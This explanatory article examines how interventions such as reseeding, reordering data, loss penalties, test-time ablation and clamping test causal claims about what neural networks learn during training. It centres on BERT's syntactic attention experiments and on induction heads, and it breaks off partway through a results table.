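# Intervention and observation in explaining neural network training: how experiments on seeds, data order, schedules and internal parts test claims about how models learn

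## Why watching a training run does not show what caused the result

Neural networks are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers. A language model's skills appear during training, sometimes gradually and sometimes in a phase change, an abrupt change within a short stretch of training. Researchers who study training dynamics try to explain why skills appear when they do. They often see a structure form inside the network shortly before a skill appears, and conclude that the structure produced the skill.

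A recording of a single training run, however complete, rarely settles whether a structure inside the network caused the result. To find out, researchers have to train the network again with something changed, following the same logic as a drug trial. Networks are easier to experiment on than patients because the same network can start again from exactly the same point, but harder because it is difficult to alter one internal structure without disturbing the ones around it.

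### What goes into a training run

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. The network combines its input with the weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, and produces an output: for many language models, a probability for every word that might come next. The loss is a single number that measures how bad those outputs are on the training examples. From the loss the training software works out the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step then moves every weight a little the other way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give the basic rule as

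θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

where θ(t) stands for all the weights after t steps, ∇L for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, and the learning rate follows a plan, the learning-rate schedule. When Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained copies of the language model BERT, each batch held 256 examples, and the schedule opened with 10,000 warm-up steps, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value.

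Most current language models are transformers, which treat text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains many attention heads, small components that compute, for each token, how much information to bring in from each of the other tokens. The small model GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. During training, a head can settle into a recognisable pattern, such as always bringing in information from the previous token.

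A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some step. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, chiefly the starting weights and the data order, meaning the sequence in which the network sees its training examples. With the architecture and the loss function held fixed, a whole training run is then a function of four inputs:

final weights = Train(starting weights, data, data order, schedule)

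Simon and colleagues write that "nothing about the learning process is hidden." Anyone with access to the run can record every weight and gradient. In their view, training is hard to understand because all these parts interact in ways too complex to follow by inspection.

An experimenter can rerun training with only one input changed, for example using a new data order but the same starting weights, data and schedule. Any difference in the result beyond numerical noise then comes from the order. Changing the seed usually changes both the starting weights and the data order.

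Researchers can also start the comparison partway through training. They start two or more continuations from one checkpoint and vary a single factor, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call a forked-run experiment in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Each continuation must copy the full training state. In the experiments of *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026), all interventions at a given state start with the same weights, the same optimizer state (running statistics about past gradients), the same position in the data stream and the same state of the random-number generator. If one of these differs by accident, the branches differ in more than the factor being tested.

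Even an experiment that starts from perfect copies of a checkpoint needs repeats. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) is a good example. The researchers picked 114 checkpoints by a mechanical rule and continued each one three times with a brief pulse of weight decay (extra pressure that shrinks the weights) and three times without. Each continuation with the pulse was paired with one without it, and both used the same random numbers. The repeats were needed to show that, over short stretches, a checkpoint's response to the pulse was highly reproducible compared with the variation between continuations.

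Attention patterns, skills and other internal structures form during training and are not inputs to Train. A researcher can set the learning rate directly, but can alter an attention pattern only by changing the loss, the architecture or the network's internal signals. Much of the difficulty in this field arises because each of these changes may affect other things too.

### Three stories behind one pair of curves

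Suppose a team trains a language model on prose and code and saves a checkpoint every thousand steps. At step 20,000, one attention head develops a sharp pattern. Wherever a bracket is open, the head brings in information from that bracket. At step 22,000, the model begins to predict the right kind of closing bracket. The pattern is the proposed cause of this skill, but at least three explanations fit what the team observed.

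In the first, the pattern causes the skill. Later layers of the network need information about which bracket is open. The head supplies it, and the layers take 2,000 steps to learn to use it.

A third factor could also cause both the head's pattern and the skill. For example, an early layer might start counting how deeply the text is nested around step 18,000. The head's pattern and the skill would both develop from that count, but the skill would take longer. It would use the count directly, with no contribution from the head.

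The pattern and the skill may also be unrelated, except that both develop during training. The network could learn the pattern from parentheses in ordinary prose, which are common, and the skill from code, which is rarer, so the skill would take longer. Neither would depend on the other or on any particular earlier event. A network can do almost nothing early in training and a great deal later, so any two of its abilities will arrive in some order, and quite a few pairs will arrive close together.

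Two series that both rise over time will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026) describes some standard precautions. The paper computes correlations within each run and counts each run once, since a hundred checkpoints of one run are not a hundred independent observations. It also subtracts the time trend from both series and correlates what remains. This makes a shared time trend less likely as the explanation, but it does not help rule out a nesting count that drives both curves, because the count would also affect what remains.

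The order in which the head's pattern and the bracket skill appeared is also weaker evidence than it seems. Barez and colleagues note that exact-match accuracy can jump while the probability the model assigns to the right answer improves smoothly. If the team scored each bracket answer only as right or wrong, the skill may have been growing since step 15,000, well before the head's pattern appeared.

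An intervention can distinguish the three explanations. The team could rerun training with a loss penalty that keeps the head, and any other head that might replace it, from forming the pattern until step 30,000. If the pattern causes the skill, the skill should not appear until after step 30,000. If it still appears at step 22,000, the first explanation is wrong. To choose between the other two, the team would have to delay the nesting count instead. If the nesting count causes both the pattern and the skill, both should appear later. If the two only happen to develop at the same time, there is no reason for either to be delayed.

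Retraining with new seeds would help less. If the skill comes early in exactly those runs where the pattern comes early, it becomes hard to believe that the two are related only because both develop as training goes on. But the nesting count could still be a third factor that causes both, since a run in which it forms early would also have the pattern and the skill early.

### Seeing a pattern and setting it

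The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes these cases. Let M = 1 mean that the pattern is present by step 21,000, and let Y = 1 mean that the model has the skill by step 25,000.

P(Y = 1 | M = 1) is the chance that a run has the skill, given that it has the pattern. To estimate it, the team trains many ordinary runs, picks out those in which the pattern formed by itself, and calculates the fraction of them that have the skill.

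P(Y = 1 | do(M = 1)) is the probability that a run has the skill when someone has put the pattern into it. The team estimates it by forcing the pattern into every run, including those that would never have formed it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), such an intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides the variable's usual causes and leaves the causes of other variables alone.

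The two numbers can differ widely. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman whose potassium deficiency makes her eat bananas and also gives her migraines, so eating bananas predicts migraines but doesn't cause them. The same figures can be used for the bracket example. Suppose that the pattern has no effect on the skill, and that 200 of 1,000 runs develop the nesting count by step 18,000. The pattern and the skill each form, independently, in 90% of the runs with the count and 10% of the runs without it.

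The pattern then forms in 180 of the 200 runs with the count and in 80 of the other 800. Of these 260 runs, 162 + 8 = 170 have the skill, or 65%, compared with 12% of the 740 runs without the pattern. If the pattern is forced into all 1,000 runs, the skill appears in 180 + 80 = 260 of them, or 26%, and the share is the same if the pattern is forbidden in all of them. A reader who saw only the 65% and the 12% would wrongly conclude that the pattern matters a great deal.

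The team could have got this right by observation if it had measured the nesting count in every run. Comparing only the 200 runs with the count, it would have found that 90% have the skill whether or not the pattern formed. The back-door criterion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, states when such a comparison gives the same answer as an intervention. Roughly, the researcher must have measured enough of the common causes to rule out every way the two variables could be related without one affecting the other. Researchers can easily measure what is inside a neural network, but they have trouble knowing what to measure, because nobody has a list of all the things like nesting counts that a network might contain.

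Training-time interventions, which are deliberate changes made while the model learns, seldom match the ideal of do(M). A penalty in the loss works against the pattern while ordinary learning continues to promote it. The encyclopedia calls this a soft intervention and gives the example of cash payments to parolees, which raise their income without replacing its other sources. Interventions can also have off-target effects, meaning they change something other than the proposed cause. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports an experiment that overwrites a layer's internal signals during training. The experiment included a control that fixes the overall size of the weights, but the paper still lists the flow of gradients, the optimizer's running statistics and the attention computation as possible routes for side effects that it had not eliminated.

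The do-notation is part of a larger scheme, Pearl's ladder. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, uses the ladder to match claims to evidence. The lowest rung covers associations, the next covers the effects of interventions, and the top covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above.

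If a layer's activity predicts whether a model will refuse a harmful request, a researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, since an earlier layer might drive both the activity and the refusal. If changing the activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that the activity affects refusal under the conditions tested. Calling the layer "the refusal mechanism" requires further evidence.

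Joshi and colleagues also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half can be read as saying more than their evidence supports. The figure depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence about how papers word their claims than about whether their findings are false.

### Finished models and their histories

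Naomi Saphra, in *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*, sorts evidence in a second way, by whether it comes from a finished model or from the model's development. Crossed with three kinds of evidence (observational, correlational and causal), this gives a grid of six cells. Filled in for the bracket example, it looks like this:

| | Finished model | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | The model has both the pattern and the skill. | The pattern appears at step 20,000, the skill at 22,000. |
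| Correlational | Across many finished models, a stronger pattern goes with more skill. | Across many runs, an earlier pattern goes with an earlier skill. |
| Causal | Switching off the head damages the skill. | Holding the pattern back during training holds the skill back. |

The prinia of her title is an African bird whose eggs carry markings peculiar to each mother. Charles Swynnerton proposed that the markings let the bird tell its own eggs from those of the cuckoo finch, which lays in other birds' nests. Other European naturalists had looked at the eggs and decided that the markings were camouflage. Later evidence from several cells of the grid favoured Swynnerton. Birds that such parasites often target have more individual egg markings than other nesting birds, which is correlational evidence from the finished product. Continents where parasitism is older have birds with more elaborate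 eggs, which Saphra treats as an observation of development. And when a targeted species spreads to an island without parasites, it loses the markings over generations. This is a natural experiment on development, and probably the hardest of the three findings to explain another way.

She warns that a structure in a finished model may be a by-product of how training runs, which the model does not need. Biologists call such traits spandrels, and the human chin is a proposed example. A structure may also be a leftover, like the human tailbone, that was useful at an earlier stage but has since been superseded. Either kind can look purposeful to someone who studies only the last checkpoint.

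Saphra's earlier essay, *Interpretability Creationism*, makes the same case against explaining a trained model as if it had no past. She also concedes that looking at more checkpoints has limits. Because "Causal claims require interventions!", as she writes, observing how a model changes during training is not enough to establish what caused the result.

### Switching off part of a finished model

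Much interpretability research falls in the bottom left cell. In a test-time ablation, researchers remove or alter part of a model at a saved checkpoint, without retraining, and see how its behavior changes. This intervention supports a causal claim, but only about how the finished model works. Chen and colleagues point out that such methods address whether a component is necessary at test time but leave open whether it was necessary during learning. If the team switches off the bracket head at step 100,000 and the model loses the skill, the finished model depends on the head. The model might still have learned the skill another way if the head had never formed its pattern.

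Ablation can also mislead about learning in the opposite direction. A network may keep a skill after the removal of a structure that it needed to learn that skill. Saphra compares such a structure to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal has wings.

The damage from removing part of a network can be hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* gives the hypothetical example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may handle French, or it may have strong connections to much of the network, so that removing it disrupts many things and French is just the one somebody tested. A structure left over from earlier in training can become entangled in this way, so that the network breaks without it even though it no longer does anything useful.

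Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, quantified some of these concerns in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a repeated sequence of four words. One natural way of coding the ablation did not switch off any individual head, because it acted after the network had mixed the outputs of all the heads. Its estimates of each head's importance had almost no correlation with those of the correct method (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

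With the correct method, removing one of the five most important heads cut the probability of the right word by about a third on average, compared with about 3% for heads picked at random and about 5% for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads matched the chosen five. But the same five heads also affected an unrelated arithmetic task. When Huang tested whether their effect was specific to copying, the evidence was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274), so part of the damage may have been general disruption. Setting a head's output to zero also produces internal signals that never occurred in training, which may cause further damage.

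Better technique can fix many of these problems, but even a flawless ablation would not help answer the question about learning.

### Needed, enough, or only earlier

The claim that the pattern matters for the skill can mean several things. Barez and colleagues call a component of a finished model necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. Claims about learning need definitions that apply to whole training runs. The pattern is necessary if runs that never form it never gain the skill. It is sufficient if supplying it, with the rest of training unchanged, gives the skill to runs that would otherwise lack it. It affects only the timing if runs with and without it become equally skilled, but at different steps.

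A pattern that is necessary for a skill is easy to confuse with one that only speeds up learning it. Suppose the team suppresses the pattern until step 30,000 and the skill appears at step 32,000. The pattern could be necessary, or the model could have gained the skill without it at step 45,000. To find out, the team would have to suppress the pattern for the whole run, and even then, a model that never gained the skill might have done so with more training.

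Supplying the pattern early tests whether it is enough to produce the skill. If the team builds it in at step 5,000 and the skill follows at step 7,000, the pattern was the only thing the skill still lacked. If the skill still appears only at step 22,000, the pattern is not enough by itself, though it may be necessary. Conversely, Joshi and colleagues point out that evidence that a component of a finished model can produce a behaviour does not show that the behaviour needs that component, because other pathways may produce it equally well.

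Researchers can repeat a training run with the same starting weights and data order but without the proposed cause, whereas most sciences cannot rerun an individual case this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ted, who was exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. In its invented figures, 11% of exposed people get the disease, compared with 6% of unexposed people. The chance that Ted would have stayed healthy without the exposure could then be anywhere from 45% to 100%, because group figures don't show how many of the exposed patients would have fallen ill anyway. Nobody can rerun Ted's life without asbestos to find out. Even with training, a single pair of runs is weak evidence, since a small disturbance can change the result for reasons unconnected with the proposed cause, but many such pairs can show how often removing that cause made the difference.

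### The designs

The experiments on training use a fairly small stock of designs, often in combination.

- Train with new seeds, to see which findings survive a different set of random choices.
- Keep the starting weights and reorder the data, to see whether the outcome depends on when the network met which examples.
- Change the schedule, for instance by lowering the learning rate for a while, to see whether two events that used to coincide still do.
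- Suppress a part while the network learns, to test whether the outcome needs it.
- Supply a part ready-made, or reward it early, to test whether the outcome then comes sooner or comes where it otherwise would not.
- Add a matched control run, which receives a similar disturbance but leaves the proposed cause alone.

A matched control for the bracket head would apply the same penalty, at the same strength, to an unrelated pattern in another head of the same layer. If that run also loses the skill, the penalty itself is probably the cause.

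### What watching is good for

All of these experiments need a hypothesis, and hypotheses come from watching. Researchers had to see a bracket pattern before they could think of suppressing it. Watching also takes little compute when checkpoints exist, while a second full run can take as much as the first. Some claims need no intervention. Saphra accepts that a static model is enough to show that a neuron responds to a certain property, or that some information is still accessible inside the network.

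Observation also provides a check on experiments. An intervention can show that a pattern is able to produce a skill, even if the skill develops differently in ordinary training. *Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* pairs its interventions with measurements of unmodified training because it uses the two designs to test different things.

A more ambitious defence of observation is that it can lead to successful predictions. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper arguing for a science of training, give the example of Darwin, who in 1862 saw an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long and predicted that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue to match. The moth was found more than four decades later, and this rightly counted in favour of the theory behind the prediction, even though Darwin had not intervened on anything.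 The closest equivalent in AI is the scaling law, a formula used to predict a model's final loss before the run begins, from the model's size and the amount of computing planned for training. Simon and colleagues likewise want a theory of learning that is judged by its quantitative predictions.

In the bracket example, a correct prediction gives little evidence about cause if the new run resembles the old ones. All three explanations imply that a team that sees the pattern at step 20,000 can expect the skill at about step 22,000. They imply different results once conditions change, for example when the new data contain no parentheses in prose. A theory that also predicts the changed cases correctly has passed a test close to an experiment, whoever made the change.

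Biderman and colleagues describe three abilities, each harder than the one before: predicting how training will turn out, intervening when it goes wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably gives the wanted result. They do not treat prediction as the goal. Each ability is a sign of understanding but does not guarantee it. Someone can predict results by fitting a curve to past runs without knowing what causes its shape, and can find a working procedure by trying enough settings.

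Researchers already routinely predict loss without examining a network's internals, but most work on predicting the sudden appearance of a skill has so far been done in hindsight. Barez and colleagues report that in nearly all demonstrations of an internal early-warning sign, the researchers first analyzed the finished network to find the sign and then traced it back through the saved checkpoints.

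## Attention to grammar in BERT: suppressing a structure while the model learns

Chen and colleagues ran a real experiment much like the imaginary one with brackets. Their model was BERT, which learns by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. The training software hides 15% of the tokens in each passage. The proposed cause was a set of attention heads that follow the grammar of a sentence, and the main outcome was the model's ability to tell acceptable English sentences from unacceptable ones.

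### Heads that follow grammar

Linguists often describe a sentence as a tree in which each word except the root has one parent, the word it depends on. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests" and the parent of "nests" is "builds".

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, checked whether attention in a fully trained BERT follows such links. They treated each of its 144 attention heads as a simple parser, whose guess for any word is the other word that gets the most attention from it. On annotated newspaper text, one head matched direct objects with their verbs 86.8% of the time, compared with 40.0% for always picking the word at the best fixed distance. The advantage was smaller for some other relations, such as compound nouns, where the best head scored 70.4% and the fixed-distance guess 70.2%. No single head did well on all relations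 together.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, tested whether such heads matter in translation models. They gave each head a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates, which removed the heads that were least needed for translation. In one model, removing 38 of the 48 heads that process the source sentence lowered translation quality by only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score. The heads that tracked grammar or adjacent words were removed last.

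Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with only as many attention heads as their pruned models had kept. The new models translated worse than the pruned ones, by about half a BLEU point for the smallest models, so heads that can be removed after training may still help a model learn.

### Two scores that did not correlate

Chen and colleagues call the pattern syntactic attention structure. They measure it with the unlabeled attachment score, which uses the best head for each grammatical relation:

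attachment score = Σ n(R) a(R) / Σ n(R)

Here n(R) is the number of word pairs with relation R in the test text, and a(R) is the share of those pairs for which the best head for R picks the right parent. A score of 1 would mean that, for every relation, some head always finds the parent.

They measured grammatical ability with the test set that Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues introduced in *BLiMP* (2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and the same sentence ending in "himself". To score a sentence with BERT, the researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden tokens. BERT gets a pair right if the acceptable sentence has the higher total, so guessing would score 0.5. Software builds the pairs from templates, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*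 (2023) criticises many of the sentences as structurally alike and implausible in meaning. A BLiMP score is therefore a rather artificial measure of how well a model handles particular constructions.

Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attachment score and either the loss or BLiMP across the 25 MultiBERTs, publicly released BERT models that differ only in their seeds. If the structure produces the ability, one might expect models with more of it to have better grammar. The R² values in the paper, −2821 and −317, must come from something other than an ordinary line fit, which cannot have a negative R² on the data used to fit it. The finding therefore rests on the scatter plots, in which Saphra, one of the paper's authors, sees no clear pattern.

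### The order of events within a run

Things looked different once the researchers followed single runs. They retrained BERT with three seeds and located each phase change at the step t where a curve f bends upward most sharply, that is, where

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest. In every run the attachment score spiked about 20,000 steps in, during a steep drop in the loss. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the BLiMP score began its own rapid rise.

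To rule out the possibility that right-or-wrong scoring had produced the abrupt rises, Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements with continuous scores. They replaced the attachment score with the amount of attention on the correct word, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the acceptable sentence. Both new scores also rose abruptly. The original scores still rose abruptly when plotted against the distance the weights had travelled instead of the number of steps, so a burst of unusually large steps is an unlikely explanation.

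The structure came first, then, and the order held across seeds, but a common cause could still explain both.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

To intervene, Chen and colleagues added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that rewards or punishes some property of the network apart from its errors:

L(x) = L_MLM(x) + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_MLM is BERT's usual loss. The sums run over every word xᵢ in the passage and every word xⱼ whose parent is xᵢ, according to an automatic parser. The syntacticity score γ is the largest attention weight from xᵢ to xⱼ in any head of any layer, plus the largest from xⱼ to xᵢ. Since γ takes each maximum over the whole model, the penalty still applies if the pattern moves to a different head.

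When the coefficient λ is positive, attention between grammatical neighbours raises the loss, so training discourages it. A negative λ has the opposite effect, and a larger magnitude strengthens the effect in either case. The suppressed runs that the researchers later released used λ = 0.001.

The experiment compared four conditions, with three seeds each. Each training step covered 256 passages of 512 tokens, so 100,000 steps total about 13 billion tokens. The ranges are standard errors.

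| Condition | Loss, 100,000 steps | BLiMP, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | BLiMP, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 1.55 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 ± 0.01 | 2.17 | 0.77 ± 0.01 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 ± 0.03 | 1.76 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 1.55 | 0.76 ± 0.02 |

The losses at 100,000 steps imply that the normal model typically assigned the hidden token a probability of about 17%, the suppressed model 13% and the promoted model 9%.

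Suppressing the structure removed both the spike in the attachment score and the sharp rise in grammar scores. Promoting it made the spike come earlier, and grammar scores also rose earlier, starting before the attachment score had finished climbing. Chen and colleagues suggest that the structure only has to reach some threshold for grammar scores to rise.

### Lifting the penalty partway through

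Runs with permanent suppression had their own early drop in loss, at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant context. When they hid one token in short passages of varying length, the suppressed model improved on the longer passages before the shorter ones. Its attention also depended less on how close a word was.

They then trained models with the penalty on from the start and switched it off at a chosen step. How well this worked depended on when that step came relative to the early drop.

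- Before the drop, a brief suppression did no harm. After release at step 3,000, the attachment score spiked sooner and higher than in normal runs, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly better.
- Releasing the model during the drop gave the worst results on every measure. Among the groups of BLiMP tests, only ellipsis (sentences that leave out a repeated phrase) did not have its lowest score there.
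- After the drop, the spike never came back, even with the penalty gone. Yet these models ended up better than the ones released during the drop.

The models released later had less time to train without the penalty, which alone could have produced this pattern. The researchers therefore also compared all the models 50,000 steps after release and found much the same pattern.

The evidence that brief suppression helps is weaker. Step 3,000 was chosen as the best of several release points using the same loss that the table reports, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. By 300,000 steps the losses were equal.

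The most useful evidence on causation is that when Chen and colleagues moved the spike to various points in training, the rise in grammar scores consistently came after it. Unrelated developments would not move together like this, but the two could still share a common cause that the penalty also delayed.

### Is the structure necessary?

BERT still develops some grammatical ability when the structure is suppressed, so the results support a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for developing such abilities. A normal BERT scores 0.24 above chance on BLiMP at 100,000 steps and a suppressed one scores 0.17, so about 70% of the ability measured this way survives. At 300,000 steps, about half survives. The researchers accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it has lost. The abrupt rise and the full score clearly need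 the structure, or something the penalty removes along with it.

Even the size of the fall is uncertain. With three seeds per condition, the gap of 0.07 is about two standard errors. Chen and colleagues report it as significant in a one-sided test, but a few more seeds would have made the estimate more precise.

The promoted runs don't show that extra structure improves the final result. Their BLiMP score matched that of normal runs at 100,000 steps, and their lead of 0.02 at 300,000 is well within the error. But they do help answer the objection that suppression hurts grammar only by making the model worse overall. The promoted models had by far the highest loss and did worst on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks for which each model gets some further training, yet they kept their BLiMP scores. The damage from suppression was fairly specific to grammar. By 300,000 steps, the suppressed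 models' GLUE average was 0.73, almost level with the normal models' 0.74, while their BLiMP score was 0.13 lower than normal.

The penalty's effect may not have been specific to the attention structure, though. Grammatically linked words are often adjacent. In the newspaper text that Clark and colleagues used, the parent of an adjective is the next word 68% of the time. Penalising attention between grammatically linked words therefore also penalises attention to nearby words, and the suppressed models did attend less to them. Many BLiMP pairs depend on one or two nearby words. The suppressed model may have failed on some of these pairs because it used too little local context of any kind, which would be an off-target effect of the penalty.

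A matched control run could separate these possibilities. For every grammatical pair in a passage, the researchers would choose two words equally far apart but not grammatically linked, and penalise attention between those instead, with the same γ and λ. If BLiMP scores fell just as far, the loss of local context would be enough to explain the result. If they hardly moved, the case for the grammatical structure would be much stronger. None of the paper's appendices reports such a run. Chen and colleagues discuss the risk that their intervention affects a related factor. They argue that the penalty is narrowly aimed and that the real cause, if it isn't exactly this structure, must be closely associated with it, but that description also fits attention to nearby words.

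### The same penalty in other models

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) comes closest to a replication. It applied this kind of penalty to small two-layer GPT-2 models, which read from left to right and predict the next token. With λ = 0.001, the attachment score rose briefly and then sank to almost zero. With λ = 0.01, it hardly rose at all. From the point where the spike would normally have come, the normal model scored best on BLiMP, the weakly penalised model came next and the strongly penalised model scored worst. This graded response is harder to attribute to chance than a single comparison, and it extends the finding to a different type of model. But a stronger penalty also removes more local context, so the missing control matters just as much here.

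Their normal GPT-2 runs also count against a strict reading of "necessary", because part of the ability appeared before the attention structure did. BLiMP scores started climbing steeply after about 4 million tokens, paused at 32 to 64 million, when the structure formed, and then climbed again.

Aoyama and Wilcox mainly studied how well a model's predictions match the time people take to read each word. This match improves early in training and later gets worse. They tested in two ways whether specialised heads cause the decline. Switching off heads one at a time in trained checkpoints gave inconsistent results, and no correlation between a head's specialisation and the effect of removing it remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. But suppressing the grammatical pattern during training generally left the finished model's predictions closer to human reading times. They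 tentatively conclude that the phase change affects what the model learns afterwards, an effect that test-time ablation would miss. They also warn that their penalties may not have suppressed the phase change completely.

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) adds evidence from the finished Pythia 1B, another left-to-right model. When researchers amplified the output of three of its attention heads, BLiMP scores improved or stayed level on sentences where a phrase is interpreted at a distance from where it appears, as in many questions. This makes it more plausible that particular heads contribute to grammatical judgments, but it doesn't show whether a model needs such heads in order to learn.

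### How a cause can fail to correlate

Saphra attributes the lack of any correlation across the 25 MultiBERTs to ordinary seeds differing too little. All of those models were trained normally, so none resembles a model in which the structure never formed. On this account, the lack of correlation does not contradict the suppression result.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that suppression lowers the attachment score from 0.5 to 0.1, and that this drop lowers the BLiMP score by 0.07. If the relationship is linear, each 0.01 change in attachment score changes BLiMP by 0.00175. Suppose also that normal seeds typically differ by 0.02 in attachment score. This would shift BLiMP by only 0.0035, while other differences between seeds shift it by perhaps 0.035, roughly the spread implied by the standard error for the three normal runs. The correlation would then be about 0.1.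 With 25 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a study would need around 800 models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

If there is a threshold, as the promoted runs suggest, the correlation could be exactly zero, because every normal BERT would be well past the threshold and further structure would make no difference. Aoyama and Wilcox interpret the null result in a compatible way, as showing that the strength of the pattern does not explain how good a model's grammar eventually becomes. In *Misleading Endpoints*, a talk on this work, Chen instead emphasizes timing, describing a structure that looks unrelated to performance at the end of training but affects what the model learns near the beginning. The experiments so far cannot distinguish a threshold from an early effect that fades.

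Comparing seeds would be more informative in a setting where some runs form the structure and others do not. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, may have found such a setting. They trained a smaller BERT on fixed sets of between 1,000 and 60,000 passages, with five seeds for each size. On small sets the models memorised the passages and the structure never formed. Above a certain size the structure appeared abruptly, together with a drop in the loss. Runs with different seeds differed much more near that size than at other sizes.

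Catteau and colleagues measured the loss and the attachment score but not BLiMP, and they did not suppress anything. The amount of data affected both measures, so it could also be their common cause. But training a few dozen seeds at the critical size, all on the same data, would provide the natural variation that the MultiBERTs lacked. If the structure matters for grammar, runs that happen to form it should score clearly better on BLiMP than runs that do not.

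## Why induction heads form suddenly: fixing parts of the circuit during training

Suppressing a structure, as in the BERT experiment, can show what a network loses without it, but not why the structure appears abruptly. To study that question in another attention pattern, the induction head, researchers gave a network parts of the mechanism ready-made and observed how it learned the rest.

### A circuit in two layers

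An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text begins "Captain Vane laughed. Captain" and each word is one token, a good guess for the next word is "Vane", even if the name never appeared in the model's training data.

Two heads in different layers produce this guess. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every head reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. In the first layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token, so the vector for "Vane" also records that "Captain" came before it. In the second layer, the induction head compares the final "Captain" with these records. The record at "Vane" matches, so the head attends to that position and copies "Vane" to the output. As Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*,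 a single layer would not be enough, because "Vane" and the second "Captain" share no information at the start.

This circuit tends to form in a phase change. According to Barez and colleagues, it appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training in the language models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, along with a small bump in the loss. A popular and plausible explanation for the suddenness was that the two heads are useless without each other, but testing it requires intervening during training.

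### A task that needs the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, built a task small enough to run on a 2018 laptop in about seven minutes. Each sequence has two images of handwritten characters from Omniglot, a standard collection, each followed by a label, and then a repeat of one of the images. If A and B are images and 0 and 1 are labels, a typical sequence is A 0 B 1 A, and the right answer is 0. The default setting uses 50 characters and five labels, paired at random in every sequence so that the network cannot memorise a label for each character.

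The network had two layers with eight attention heads each and no other processing layers. Early in training it learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy, and then stopped improving for a while. The loss then dropped suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network also did well on characters and pairs of labels it had not seen in training.

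Singh and colleagues divide the circuit's work into five steps:

1. At each label, a first-layer head attends to the image just before it.
2. The head copies information about that image into the label's vector.
3. The second-layer head reads the right part of each vector: the final image as its query (what to search for), the copied image information as its keys (what to compare the query with), and the labels as its values (what to copy).
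4. The head matches the query to a key, and so attends to the correct label.
5. The head copies that label to the output.

### Holding some steps at their ideal

Clamping sets chosen activations (the network's internal signals) to ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns normally. To clamp step 1, for example, the researchers made one first-layer head put all its attention on the previous token from the start of training. Clamping is closer to Pearl's do-operation than adding a penalty to the loss is.

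Freezing weights from a finished network is simpler, but it gave misleading results. When Singh and colleagues froze a finished first layer and trained a new second layer on top, learning was much faster if both layers came from the same seed. Networks with different starting weights store the same information in different directions of their vectors, so a second layer from another seed first had to learn which directions the first layer used.

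For the main experiment they left only one second-layer head active, the one that learned fastest.

| Steps supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention (step 1) | Steps 2 to 5 | Much the same |
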